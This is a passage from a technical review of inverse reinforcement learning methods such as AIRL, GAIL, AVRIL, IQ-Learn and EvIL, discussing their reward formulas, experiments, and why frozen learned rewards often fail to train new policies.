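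They propose adding an absorbing state, which the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves, and learning its reward with the discriminator, as for any other state. If the absorbing state also has D = 0.1, the agent loses 2.2 per step forever, a discounted total of 220, whether it falls now or later, so it gains nothing by falling early. If the expert rarely falls, the discriminator can learn to associate the absorbing state with the policy, which makes falling worse than walking. The absorbing state also helps AIRL, whose reward is determined only up to a constant. If the constant applies in the absorbing state too, it adds the same total to every trajectory and cannot change the best policy.

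In two tasks where a simulated robot arm had to reach or push blocks quickly, GAIL's reward without the correction failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations. DAC soon learned both. Kostrikov and colleagues also ran AIRL's discriminator with and without learned absorbing rewards, and concluded that the signed reward needs them too. This is only a partial test of AIRL, because their policy algorithm, TD3, is deterministic and has no action density to put into AIRL's formula.

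Blondé and colleagues, by contrast, found that GAIL's always-positive reward did far better than the signed one, even with absorbing states. The difference was smaller on Half-Cheetah, the only robot they tested that cannot end an episode early. This suggests the positive reward still benefited from a survival bonus.

### What mattered across 500,000 agents

The study by Orsini and colleagues is the best evidence on which reward to use, because it varied the other settings at the same time. It used ten tasks, five with simulated robots and five manipulation tasks with a robotic hand, two of which used human demonstrations. Each task had 11 demonstrations, and the algorithm saw only every twentieth step of them. The researchers first trained more than 120,000 agents, choosing values for 57 settings at random. They then removed clearly poor options and trained another 250,000. They scored each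 choice by the 95th percentile of its results, which is roughly the best result a user could expect from trying 13 random configurations.

GAIL's reward did far better than the others on tasks where better behaviour coincides with longer episodes, but adding absorbing states removed this advantage. AIRL's signed reward then did best on every task with computer-generated demonstrations, and log D did nearly as well. A fourth reward, from the FAIRL method, did much worse, probably because it contains an exponential that can become very large. Rescaling the observations often affected results more than the choice of reward or policy algorithm, but it helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

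With human demonstrations, the ranking changed, and GAIL's reward outperformed AIRL's on opening a door and hammering a nail. The discriminator also needed more regularisation, fewer hidden units and a lower learning rate. Spectral normalisation, the best regulariser elsewhere, performed worse than a loss function that treats the policy's steps as unlabelled rather than as definitely non-expert. On the door task, hiding the expert's actions from the discriminator worked even better.

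Orsini and colleagues suggest that the best reward changed because the agent may have been unable to match the human demonstrators perfectly. People pause to think, and these demonstrators chose when to stop, while the agent always had to act for exactly 200 steps. The Jensen–Shannon divergence that GAIL minimises is at most log 2, which limits the penalty for differences the agent cannot avoid. With an optimal discriminator, AIRL's reward minimises KL(policy ‖ expert), which becomes infinite if the policy ever visits a state that the expert never does.

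The study tested only two environments, which is too few to establish a general rule, and it measured how quickly policies learned, not the quality of their rewards. Still, nearly all the evidence for AIRL comes from computer-generated experts, whose demonstrations suit its reward best.

### Convergence theory and control

*C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier convergence results for GAIL. One shows that GAIL converges to a stationary point, which need not be the expert's policy. Proofs that it reaches the expert's policy make strong assumptions, such as independent samples and linear dynamics, or a strongly concave objective. None of these results covers AIRL's discriminator.

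Luo and colleagues then ask whether GAIL would stay at the expert's policy if it got there. They treat training as a continuous process and check whether all rates of change are zero when π = π_E and D = 0.5. The discriminator's rate is zero, but the policy's is not. Every action earns the same reward at this point, so only GAIL's entropy bonus still changes the policy, making it more random. In the 80–20 example, an entropy weight of 0.1 would move the balance point to about 76–24. Removing the bonus fixes this but also removes its help with exploration.

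AIRL has this flaw only if the policy's algorithm adds a second entropy bonus, as SAC does. Fu and colleagues list entropy weights of 0.1 for their robots and 1.0 for the point mass. If these were added to AIRL's own bonus, their policies would also have fallen slightly short of matching the expert.

Luo and colleagues try to fix GAIL by adding correction terms from control theory to the discriminator and the policy. They prove that the corrected system returns to the expert's policy after a small disturbance, but only when each trajectory lasts one step. The proof requires the system's matrix of derivatives to have a negative trace and a positive determinant. The uncorrected one-step system also meets this condition at its own equilibrium whenever the entropy weight is positive. The theory therefore shows that GAIL settles on a policy other than the expert's, but it does not explain why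 GAIL oscillates.

The policy's correction also depends on π_E, which is what the algorithm is trying to learn. The practical method, C-GAIL, therefore keeps only the discriminator's correction, a penalty of

(k/2)(D(s,a) − ½)²

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this version has no convergence guarantee, even for one step. The penalty probably works as other regularisers do, by keeping the discriminator from improving too quickly relative to the policy.

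The experiments are more convincing than the theory. Adding the penalty to DAC made learning on Hopper five times faster and reduced the oscillations on Ant about tenfold. Adding it to the original GAIL raised the score on Ant from 2,087 ± 187 to 2,411 ± 21, compared with the expert's 2,408. Plain AIRL scored −121 on the same task, and a random policy scored −349. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, AIRL had reached about 80% of the expert's return on their version of Ant. These differences suggest that AIRL's performance depends heavily on its implementation and settings.

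Luo and colleagues did not apply the penalty to AIRL. In AIRL, D = ½ means exp(f) = π(a|s), so until training converges, the penalty would pull the learned reward towards the current policy's behaviour and away from the expert's.

Some researchers prefer to avoid the adversarial loop. Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) tuned a range of imitation methods in a common setup, and their main recommendation in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* was to consider non-adversarial ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, recover a reward without alternating updates. They train a generative policy on the demonstrations, use it to estimate the soft Q and V, calibrate these values, and then compute the reward from the soft recursion. They train each network only once, on fixed targets, and in most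 of their tests this took between a third and half as long as the fastest alternative.

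## Variational methods without a discriminator (2019 onward)

Variational inference can avoid the adversarial loop by treating the expert's reward as an unobserved variable and fitting it to the demonstrations by maximising a single objective. Other methods also drop the variational bound and work with value functions or feature totals. Most of these methods are easier to train than AIRL, but many rewards can explain the same expert's behaviour, and the methods often select one for mathematical convenience.

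### AVRIL: the reward as the latent variable

Adversarial methods require running a policy in the environment during training, which is unacceptable when the policy would be treating patients in intensive care. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore designed AVRIL (approximate variational reward imitation learning) to learn from records alone. Like other Bayesian methods, it aims to estimate a probability distribution over rewards, which also shows where the reward is uncertain.

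The model assumes that the expert in state s chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ_R(s,a)). Q_R is the value of the action under reward R, without an entropy bonus, and β measures how reliably the expert picks the best action. Earlier Bayesian methods sampled thousands of candidate rewards and solved a reinforcement learning problem for each one to find Q_R.

AVRIL replaces the sampling with an encoder, a network that reads a state and action and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution q over the reward. The prior p is a standard normal distribution. The evidence lower bound is

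E_q[Σ log π(a|s,R)] − KL(q(R) ‖ p(R))

where the sum runs over the demonstrated steps. The first term still requires Q_R for every sampled reward, and its gradient would have to pass back through the reinforcement learning run that produced Q_R. Chan and van der Schaar therefore train a second network, Q_θ(s,a), to stand in for Q_R. Its softmax is the policy.

This substitution alone would disconnect the two networks. Q_θ would simply clone the expert's actions, and the encoder would output the prior, which makes its divergence zero. To reconnect them, AVRIL uses the fact that a Q-function implies a reward for each step:

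δ = Q_θ(s,a) − γQ_θ(s',a')

where s' and a' are the next recorded state and action. AVRIL requires δ to be likely under the encoder's distribution, so the average of −log q(δ) must stay below a threshold. With this constraint written as a penalty of weight λ, the objective for each demonstrated step is

log [exp(βQ_θ(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ_θ(s,b))] − KL(q(R(s,a)) ‖ N(0,1)) + λ log q(δ)

Suppose Q_θ is 5 at both this step and the next, and γ = 0.9. The implied reward δ is then 5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.5. If the encoder's distribution has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the implied reward is five standard deviations above the mean, and log q(δ) is −12.7. If the mean were 0.5, log q(δ) would be −0.2. The gradient raises the encoder's mean and also adjusts the Q-values to lower the implied reward.

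Every term in AVRIL's objective depends only on a recorded step and the outputs of the two networks. AVRIL therefore needs no simulator, and one gradient step updates both networks without an inner loop of reinforcement learning. Training takes minutes on the paper's tasks.

### What the uncertainty measures

However, the objective is no longer a lower bound on the likelihood of the demonstrations, because the likelihood term uses one Q-function instead of averaging over possible rewards. Chan and van der Schaar themselves call the joint optimisation "theoretically suspect" and leave guarantees to later work.

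The substitution also changes the meaning of the encoder's variance. Unlike the variance of a Bayesian posterior, it does not shrink as evidence accumulates. In AVRIL's printed objective, the divergence and the penalty both sum over the same demonstrated steps, so a hundred visits to a state multiply both by a hundred and leave the optimal variance unchanged. For a step with an implied reward of zero, that variance is 1 − λ.

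Random transitions also widen the encoder's distribution. If an action can lead to either of two states whose Q-values differ by 2, the implied rewards differ by 1.8 when γ = 0.9. The distribution has to cover both rewards, even if unlimited data leave no doubt about the true one.

In a small gridworld, the learned standard deviation was high where the expert seldom went. High values are therefore a useful warning that the demonstrations give little information about a region, but the result doesn't show that the variance is calibrated where there are demonstrations.

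### Medical and control experiments

The medical tests used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, with one step per patient per day. In one task, the policy decided whether to ventilate the patient. In the other, it also decided whether to give antibiotics, which made four possible actions. The records contain no reward, so Chan and van der Schaar measured how well each policy predicted the doctors' decisions in held-out data.

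AVRIL had the highest accuracy and average precision on both tasks. On ventilation, its area under the ROC curve was 0.917, and the five other methods scored between 0.905 and 0.920. This area is the chance that a policy ranks a random ventilated day above a random unventilated one.

These scores measure the policy. To test the reward, the researchers froze it and used it to train a new Q-network on the same records. The new policy scored 0.904, just below the weakest of the other methods. The reward therefore captures most of what the policy learned, at least for the patients and treatments in these records.

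A plot of the learned reward shows the reward for ventilation rising as a patient's blood oxygen falls. This makes medical sense, but a cloned policy would also ventilate more often when oxygen is low, and AVRIL ties its reward to such a policy. The plot is therefore weak evidence that the encoder has recovered the doctors' goals.

The control tests used the standard CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander simulations. Each method received 1 to 15 demonstrations containing only every twentieth step (every fifth for LunarLander), and each trained policy then ran for 300 episodes. AVRIL reached the demonstrator's level on all three tasks, but sometimes needed more demonstrations than methods that only imitate.

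In PEMIRL's auto-encoder the reward is the decoder, whereas in AVRIL's the encoder outputs the reward and the Q-function, Q_θ, serves as the decoder. Q_θ is only loosely a decoder, since it never takes a sampled reward as input and depends on the encoder only through the penalty. AVRIL also learns one reward for all the demonstrations, so it averages over demonstrations with different goals, as AIRL does.

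### A latent variable that predicts the next state

Kusari (2019), in *CWAE-IRL*, had already treated the reward as a latent variable, using a more literal auto-encoder. The encoder takes a state, an action and the next state, and outputs a distribution over a single number, r. The decoder takes the state, the action and a sample of r, and is trained to reconstruct the next state. A further term keeps the distribution of r close to a standard normal. For this term, Kusari replaced the usual KL divergence with a distance between samples, because the divergence became very large on the small dataset.

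Nothing in this loss makes r a reward, because the loss contains no policy or return and involves no assumption that the expert is trying to achieve anything. The decoder already has the state and action, so r helps only by providing information about the next state that they don't. In Kusari's first test, a grid called objectworld, each move has a 30% chance of going in a random direction, so the most useful thing for r to encode is where the agent slipped. The sign of r is also arbitrary, because the loss stays the same if the encoder outputs −r and the decoder is adjusted to match.

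The latent variable in CWAE-IRL is a reward in name only, and the experiments don't show otherwise. On objectworld, Kusari compares heat maps by eye and finds that the method's map resembles the true reward better than those of three older methods. On a pendulum task, the average difference between r and the true reward stays near zero. But the true reward is itself near zero whenever the pendulum is upright and still, so an encoder that always output zero would also do well once the expert had balanced the pendulum. Kusari did not train an agent on the recovered values.

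### A lower bound that still needs a classifier

Gui and Doshi (2023), in *A Novel Variational Lower Bound For Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a reward and a policy together. They attach a yes-or-no variable O to each step, meaning that the action was optimal, and derive the bound

log p(τ) ≥ constant − Σ KL(q(O|r) ‖ p(O|s,a))

A classifier learns to separate the expert's steps from the learner's, which supplies p(O|s,a), where O indicates whether a step is optimal. The other distribution, q(O|r), sets the probability of "optimal" to the sigmoid of r + γV(s') − V(s), the advantage under the learned reward. The reward network learns to make the two distributions agree, and the policy trains on the learned reward.

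However, the constant in this bound already equals log p(τ). In Gui and Doshi's model, the probability of an action doesn't depend on the reward, so the demonstrations are equally likely under every reward. Raising the bound only makes the reward agree with the classifier, which supplies all the information about the expert. This classifier is a discriminator, and Gui and Doshi accept that their method is adversarial and list unstable training among its limitations.

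The reward also goes flat in the same way as GAIL's. Once the learner matches the expert, the best classifier outputs 0.5 for every step. The advantage must then be zero, so r = V(s) − γV(s'). This is a shaped version of a reward that is zero everywhere, and it gives a new agent no reason to prefer any action. (One of the paper's formulas puts the advantage inside an extra exponential, which would stop q from ever falling below one half.)

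The method produced good policies, scoring 5,422 on the simulated Ant, compared with 4,360 for AIRL, 5,321 for GAIL and 5,547 for the expert. On a task in which a robot arm feeds a person, it scored 88, compared with −76 for AIRL and 118 for the expert. These scores are the returns of policies trained alongside the reward, so they don't show that the reward could train another agent.

### IQ-Learn: one function for reward and policy

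The softmax of a soft Q-function gives a policy, and the Q-function also implies a reward. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, use this to reduce the game between reward and policy to a problem with one unknown. For a fixed policy, every reward corresponds to exactly one soft Q-function, so the search over rewards can become a search over Q. For a fixed Q, the best policy is its softmax. Substituting that policy leaves

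maximise over Q: E_expert[φ(Q(s,a) − γV(s'))] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)]

where V is the soft value that goes with Q, and φ(x) = x − x²/(4α) penalises large implied rewards. The objective is concave in Q, so it has no false peaks, although this is no longer guaranteed in terms of a neural network's weights.

Kang shows that this objective is close to behavioural cloning. Without the squared penalty, it equals the average log-probability that the softmax of Q gives to the expert's actions. Adding any function of the state to Q leaves it unchanged, so only the penalty determines which of the rewards that fit the expert's actions is selected.

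Chan and van der Schaar prove that when the mean of AVRIL's encoder equals the average implied reward, the KL term contributes half the square of that average. AVRIL's offline objective is then, like IQ-Learn's, a cloning loss plus a penalty on squared implied rewards. But AVRIL uses the Q-value of the next recorded action where IQ-Learn uses V(s'), and it adds a separate reward network with a variance.

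The smallest reward is not generally the right one. In the earlier example, going left leads to a goal worth 1 and going right leads to a dead end. With γ = 0.9, a soft-optimal expert goes left 71% of the time. Among the rewards that reproduce this, the one with the smallest average square over the expert's steps is:

| | True reward | Smallest reward that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Going left | 0 | 0.14 |
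| Going right | 0 | −0.35 |
| Goal | 1 | 0.13 |
| Dead end | 0 | −0.32 |

If someone swaps the exits, going left is worth 0.14 − 0.29 = −0.14 and going right is worth −0.35 + 0.12 = −0.24, so a new agent still prefers left, which now leads to the dead end. Both methods have state-only versions, which would avoid this particular error.

IQ-Learn imitates experts very well. When Garg and colleagues repeated AVRIL's control tests, IQ-Learn clearly outperformed AVRIL and matched the expert on Acrobot from a single demonstration. With one demonstration and access to the environment, IQ-Learn scored 5,227 on Humanoid, compared with 233 for GAIL and 5,313 for the expert.

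Garg and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between IQ-Learn's rewards and the true rewards on Hopper, but they compare totals for whole episodes. GAIL's reward reached 0.90 on the same measure, although it becomes constant when training succeeds. Both rewards may largely track how long the robot stays upright, so episode totals can agree even when the rewards for individual steps don't. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that IQ-Learn's rewards depend on the dynamics and don't transfer easily.

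### Maximum likelihood without the classifier

*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* keeps a separate reward network but trains it directly on the likelihood. Its method, ML-IRL, alternates one step of policy improvement with one reward update along the likelihood gradient. It estimates this gradient from one expert trajectory and one policy trajectory. ML-IRL follows the likelihood gradient throughout training, whereas AIRL's discriminator approximates it only when its output is near 0.5, so an overconfident classifier can't distort ML-IRL's updates. The policy can still lag behind the reward, so the theory makes the reward change slowly enough for the policy to keep up. The average squared gradient then falls in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds, so training approaches a point where the likelihood stops improving. For a reward linear in known features,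 this point is the global optimum. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) extends the theory to neural-network rewards, but its guarantee requires very wide networks.

Maximum likelihood doesn't remove the ambiguity from reward shaping, so the transfer experiments use a state-only reward. On the ant with two disabled legs, a policy trained on ML-IRL's reward scored 188, compared with 320 for the true reward and −1 for IQ-Learn's. The paper lists AIRL at 130.3, the same score Fu and colleagues published in 2017 using a different policy algorithm, so it may not come from a new run. In a second test, the methods trained on the disabled ant using demonstrations from the intact one. ML-IRL scored 222 and AIRL −5.

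ML-IRL still requires interaction with the environment during training. An offline version replaces the environment with a learned model, but Kang notes that this version is then subject to the model's errors and again has to solve a full reinforcement learning problem within each reward update.

### Successor features: a formula in place of the discriminator

*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) returns to matching feature totals, with features that a network learns. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the weights that best separate the expert from the policy are proportional to the expert's discounted feature totals minus the policy's. For example, if the expert's totals for two features are 10 and 2, and the policy's are 7 and 2, the reward depends only on the first feature. A network estimates the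 policy's totals from the policy's experience, and the policy improves by reducing the difference.

The method works from a single demonstration without recorded actions. Across ten control tasks, its average score was 16% higher than that of the competing methods, which included IQ-Learn and three adversarial methods, but not AIRL. But it is of little use for inferring a reward, because the weights change with the policy, and once the totals match, their difference is zero and no longer ranks any behaviour above another.

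### Recovering values in sequence

The loop-free method of Chen and colleagues starts from a diffusion policy, a generative model that turns random noise into expert-like actions. The model learns the direction in which a small change makes an action more likely. For a soft-optimal expert, the soft Q-value rises in the same direction. A network can therefore learn Q by matching its slope with respect to the action to the slope learned by the diffusion policy. An extra term keeps the Q-values of expert actions slightly above those of nearby actions.

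Slopes with respect to the action don't determine how one state compares with another, so this stage leaves an unknown offset for each state. The method sets Q to zero in states where an episode has ended. Elsewhere, the offset again comes from a preference for small rewards, here by keeping the squared implied rewards small. Removing this preference made the results worse on every type of task tested. Once the offsets are chosen, the method computes the reward from Q and V.

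Kang describes an alternative called GLADIUS, which fits Q to the expert's choices and also requires Q to satisfy the soft recursion for an anchor action, whose reward is already known. This known reward determines the offset. GLADIUS also trains an extra network to correct for the randomness of the next state, which would otherwise bias the squared error.

Chen and colleagues provide the most direct comparison with AIRL. They computed the Pearson correlation between each learned reward and the true reward on the same individual steps, and averaged over five runs.

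| | Loop-free | AIRL | ML-IRL | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Medium maze | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Large maze | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Robot kitchen | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Pushing a block | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Turning a pen | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Average | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.53 |

AIRL is close to ML-IRL on average here and well ahead of IQ-Learn, whose correlations are much lower than the 0.99 for episode totals on Hopper. Of these four methods, the loop-free one has the highest correlation on every task, but its lead is slight on the last two, and the table doesn't show the spread between runs. DIFO, a diffusion-based relative of GAIL that the researchers also tested, did better at pushing a block, with 0.83. On the kitchen task, the loop-free method took 1.9 hours, including training the diffusion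 policy, while AIRL took 9.6.

A correlation can understate how useful a reward is, because shaping can lower the correlation without changing the best policy. Chen and colleagues therefore also trained new policies on the loop-free rewards in the mazes and the kitchen, and these policies performed at or near the level of the best alternatives. The researchers trained them in the original environments, so the results don't show whether the rewards would still work if the dynamics changed.

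## When the policy succeeds but its reward cannot train another (2023 onward)

Some rewards, once frozen, fail to train a new policy from scratch, even in the environment that the demonstrations came from, although the policy trained alongside them does well. This problem, called relearning failure, appeared before AIRL, on guided cost learning's almond-pouring task.

Fu and colleagues designed AIRL to produce reusable rewards, and its state-only rewards did train new policies in altered environments. But they acknowledged in an appendix that rewards from the end of training are commonly "difficult to optimize from scratch". Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) made the stronger claim in *f-IRL* that adversarial rewards cannot train a new policy at all after convergence. Their evidence against AIRL is weak because the policy trained alongside its reward had already failed. From 2023, other researchers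 measured the problem more directly.

### How the final reward goes wrong

The first policy learns from a long sequence of rewards, not from the final reward alone. Each update corrects the reward mainly in the states that the expert and the current policy visit.

Suppose a simulated robot is learning to walk. Its early policies fall over, so the discriminator learns to give a low reward for lying on the floor, and the policy learns to stay upright. From then on, neither the expert nor the policy lies on the floor, and those states disappear from the discriminator's data. Their reward can still change, because a single network computes the reward for every state. Adjusting its weights to refine the robot's stride also alters its output elsewhere. The rewards might end up like this:

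| | Early reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walking steadily | +2.0 | +0.2 |
| Stumbling | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Lying on the floor | −2.0 | +0.3 |

The first policy already walks, and small changes to its gait make it stumble, so it keeps walking. A new policy starts with random weights and soon falls. It then receives a reward of 0.3 per step while on the floor, which is more than it would receive for walking.

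AIRL's formula allows this because the optimal f depends on how often the expert visits a state relative to the policy. On the floor, both frequencies are zero, so any value of f fits the data. AIRL's recovery theorem assumes f is correct in every state, including those missing from a finite dataset.

In this example, the new policy would fail however long it trained, because the reward is higher for the wrong behaviour. The error would be less serious if the final reward were −0.5 for both stumbling and lying down. Walking would still have the highest reward, but nothing would guide a new policy towards it.

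*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports this less serious error in AIRL. In the test task, a point had to reach the centre of a plane, and the four demonstrations approached it from different directions. AIRL's reward was high along the demonstrated paths and low everywhere else. New policies trained on this reward ended 0.08 from the goal when they started where the demonstrations did, the same distance as AIRL's own policy. From other starting positions, they ended 0.53 away on average, with wide variation between runs. Tripling the training steps reduced that average to 0.08, so the reward peaked in about the right place but gave little guidance on the way there.

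On a task where a robot arm had to reach a target, new policies trained on AIRL's reward succeeded 96% of the time with the original range of targets. With a much wider range, they succeeded 34% of the time, slightly less than the 38% from reusing AIRL's policy. Szot and colleagues propose changing the reward so that updating a policy on it moves the policy's actions closer to the expert's, and their method reached 76%.

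These results show that AIRL's rewards can pass the relearning test on simple tasks. They also suggest why the test is harder for a walking robot, whose early random actions quickly take it into states that the expert never visits.

### Better policies, worse rewards

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) studies rewards learned from preferences instead of demonstrations. A labeller compares two short clips of behaviour, and a network learns to give the preferred clip a higher total reward. A policy called the sampler trains on this reward and supplies the next clips. The researchers then froze the reward and trained a new policy on it, the "relearner", from random weights. They had generated the preferences from a known true reward, so they could score both policies against that reward.

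McKinney and colleagues found that training the sampler for longer on HalfCheetah made the sampler better but the relearners worse. Every run used 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, and only the sampler's total training varied, from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each amount of training, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each reward.

The range of clips may explain this result. With 8 million steps, most clips came from a sampler that already ran well, so the reward network was trained on little poor running and few examples of the transition from poor to good. With 1 million steps, the clips covered a wider range. McKinney and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, since they varied the number of steps and did not directly vary the range of clips.

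A second experiment shows the error on a 20 × 20 grid, whose inside and outside halves are joined by a narrow doorway. The true reward favours staying inside. The samplers usually stayed there, which left the reward outside largely unconstrained. Some reward networks gave a few outside squares a higher value than any inside square. Relearners given these rewards left the inside half and received almost no true reward. The researchers computed each relearner's soft-optimal policy directly, so slow learning cannot explain the failure.

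Averaging five reward networks fixed the problem. Each network trained on a different resampling of the data, so their errors on unvisited squares differed. If one network gives a square 20 and the other four give it 0, the average is 4, which is less than the 10 for an inside square. With the averaged reward, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers themselves performed about the same with one network or five, so the problem was not visible in their scores.

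The effect is not universal. In a smaller grid, more practice eventually moved the learned reward further from the true one without noticeably harming new policies trained on it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeated the test on flawed rewards with learned corrections, and these mostly trained new policies successfully. In a glucose-monitoring task, however, performance got worse when the new policy trained for much longer than the reward had.

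The coverage problem should also affect AIRL, because there too the policy determines much of the reward's training data. In preference learning, a comparison between two clips stays valid whatever the policy does later, and the dataset keeps old comparisons. AIRL's target for f changes with the policy, and its discriminator discards samples more than 20 iterations old, so the problem could be worse in AIRL. The HalfCheetah results can't show how much worse.

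### Learning one reward from many tasks

Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, tested AIRL's discriminator on a simulated robot arm. They split the reward into a known task reward, such as closing a drawer, and an unknown "common-sense" reward for how the arm should move. One common-sense reward favours a target speed:

r(s,s') = −C · | ‖ℓ(s') − ℓ(s)‖ − 0.8 |

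Here ℓ is the gripper's position and C is a positive weight. The other favours actions with a total size of 3. The discriminator adds the known task reward to f, so f only has to learn the common-sense part.

With 60,000 demonstrations of one task and one target position, the jointly trained policy learned the right speed. New agents trained on the final reward, with the same task and target, completed the task every time but did not move at the right speed. The correlation between the learned and true speed rewards was 0.18.

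The failed retraining is stronger evidence than the correlation, because shaping alone can lower the correlation. The two kinds of training also differed in one other way. The first policy received the learned reward scaled by its progress on the task, while new agents received it at full weight. But rewards learned from many tasks worked despite the same difference.

Glazer and colleagues then varied the demonstrations. The table gives new agents' speeds and action sizes as fractions of their targets.

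| Demonstrations used for the reward | New agent's task | Speed | Action size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, five targets | Same task, new targets | 0.82–0.93 | 0.90–0.92 |
| One task, five targets | Different task | 0.20–0.50 | 0.43–0.63 |
| Six tasks, five targets each | Unseen task | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| None (task reward only) | Unseen task | 0.40 | 0.52 |

Training on five target positions was enough for the reward to work at new positions. More data does not explain this, because the five-target experiments used 50,000 demonstrations, fewer than the single-target experiment. On a different task, however, a reward trained this way worked about as well as no learned reward. Training on six tasks solved this problem and raised the correlation with the true speed reward on an unseen task to 0.88.

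With one task, f can separate the expert from the policy by details unrelated to speed, such as the arm's position at a certain point in the movement. Few such details stay the same across 30 combinations of task and target, but the preferred speed does. More tasks also take the policies through more states, so this experiment can't distinguish the effect of better coverage from that of fewer coincidental patterns.

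The remedy depends on knowing the task reward. A version of AIRL that had to learn the whole reward from several tasks completed only 67.5% of attempts in the speed experiment, even though it also received demonstrations of the test task. Using SAC to train the policies may partly explain the single-task failure, since AIRL's rewards were less reusable with SAC than with PPO in earlier transfer experiments. The true rewards here also depend on the action or the next state, so AIRL's recovery theorem doesn't cover them.

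### Resets and evolved shaping

*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) traces relearning failure to a shortcut that made inverse reinforcement learning computationally practical. Classical methods fully optimise a policy after every reward update, so they repeatedly test whether the reward can produce a good policy. GAIL and AIRL make only a small policy update each time. *EvIL* is designed to keep these small updates and still produce a reward that can train a new policy.

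The experiments used four simulated robots (Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid), with 100 expert trajectories for each. The conventional baseline was a GAIL-style method with a state-only discriminator. New policies trained on the baseline's final reward got a negative return on Ant and stopped improving well short of the expert on the other three.

Their improved method, IRL++, makes three main changes:

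- A buffer keeps trajectories from all earlier policies, so the discriminator still trains on early mistakes.
- Five discriminators train on data from five different policies, and the reward is their average. This covers more states and dilutes individual errors.
- The algorithm occasionally resets a policy to random weights, less often as training goes on. The discriminator then has to score a beginner's behaviour again.

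An ablation measured the correlation between the learned and true rewards, with five agents.

| | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Conventional method | 0.14 |
| Conventional, with buffer | 0.43 |
| Conventional, with resets | 0.63 |
| All changes | 0.67 |
| All changes except the buffer | 0.57 |
| All changes except resets | 0.25 |

Resets matter most, as we would expect if the failure comes from the states a new policy visits. A larger reward network made the conventional method worse, so lack of capacity is not the cause. But the correlations cover only states the learner visited, so they may miss errors elsewhere.

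Given enough time, new policies trained on IRL++ rewards did much better than those trained on conventional rewards, but they still learned slowly on Walker and Ant. The full method, EvIL, therefore adds a shaping term after the reward has been learned. The ideal potential function Φ for this term is the optimal value function, because an agent can then choose the best action without looking ahead.

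Demonstrations don't reveal this function, so EvIL searches for a helpful Φ by trial and error, using an evolution strategy:

1. Make 64 copies of the network for Φ and add different random noise to each copy's weights.
2. For each copy, train a new policy on the learned reward plus Φ(s') − Φ(s).
3. Add up the policy's returns after every update. This total, the area under its learning curve, is high if the policy learns quickly.
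4. Move the weights of Φ towards the noise that gave the best totals, and repeat.

The last step of each episode adds Φ(first state) − Φ(last state), so the shaping terms sum to zero over the episode and can't change which policy has the highest undiscounted return. The search ran for 300 generations, or 19,200 short training runs, which is practical only in a simulator that needs little compute.

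With evolved shaping, new policies matched or exceeded the expert on Hopper and Humanoid. On Ant, they scored thousands of points more than policies trained on the conventional reward. Using the expert's own value function as Φ helped on Ant but slowed learning on the other three robots. Sapora and colleagues suggest that this function is accurate mainly in the states the expert visits, and that a new policy needs guidance in others.

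The shaping also helped when the dynamics changed. EvIL outperformed IRL++ when 5% of actions were random and when the robots' limb lengths and joint ranges varied. This points to a drawback of discarding the shaping term h, as AIRL does. The best policy stays the same without h, but it can be harder to find. Keeping h might help a new agent, although h has the same coverage problem as the expert's value function.

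### Three explanations

A learned reward can fail to train a new policy because it contains shaping tied to the old dynamics, because its training data left out important states, or because the discriminator became uninformative. These explanations predict different results:

| Test of the frozen reward | Shaping tied to old dynamics | Poor coverage | Uninformative discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
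| New policy in the original environment | Succeeds | Can fail | Fails |
| Same, but starting from a copy of the expert's policy | Stays good | Stays good at first | Drifts away |
| New policy after the dynamics change | Can fail | Can fail | Fails |

Shaping alone can slow learning, but it can't make the expert's behaviour suboptimal in the original environment. It therefore doesn't explain why a new policy settles on the wrong behaviour there. AIRL's split into g and h addresses only shaping.

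When the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, GAIL's reward is uninformative, but AIRL's f is still informative. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) points out that a discriminator that classifies perfectly can also produce a nearly constant reward. Recording the discriminator's outputs would distinguish the two cases, since they would be near 0.5 in the first and near 0 or 1 in the second.

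Poor coverage is the best-supported explanation for relearning failure. McKinney and colleagues' grid shows that it can cause the failure without a discriminator, since preference learning doesn't use one. EvIL's ablation is less decisive because resets and old trajectories also give the discriminator steps it can still distinguish from the expert's. Starting a new agent from the expert's policy would help separate the two explanations, but McKinney, Glazer, Sapora and their colleagues don't report that test.

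These three studies show that a good policy trained jointly with the reward is no evidence that the final reward is reusable. They don't refute AIRL's successful transfer results, because none of them tested AIRL in its original form, with a state-only g, a separate h and TRPO.

### What the first policy's score hides

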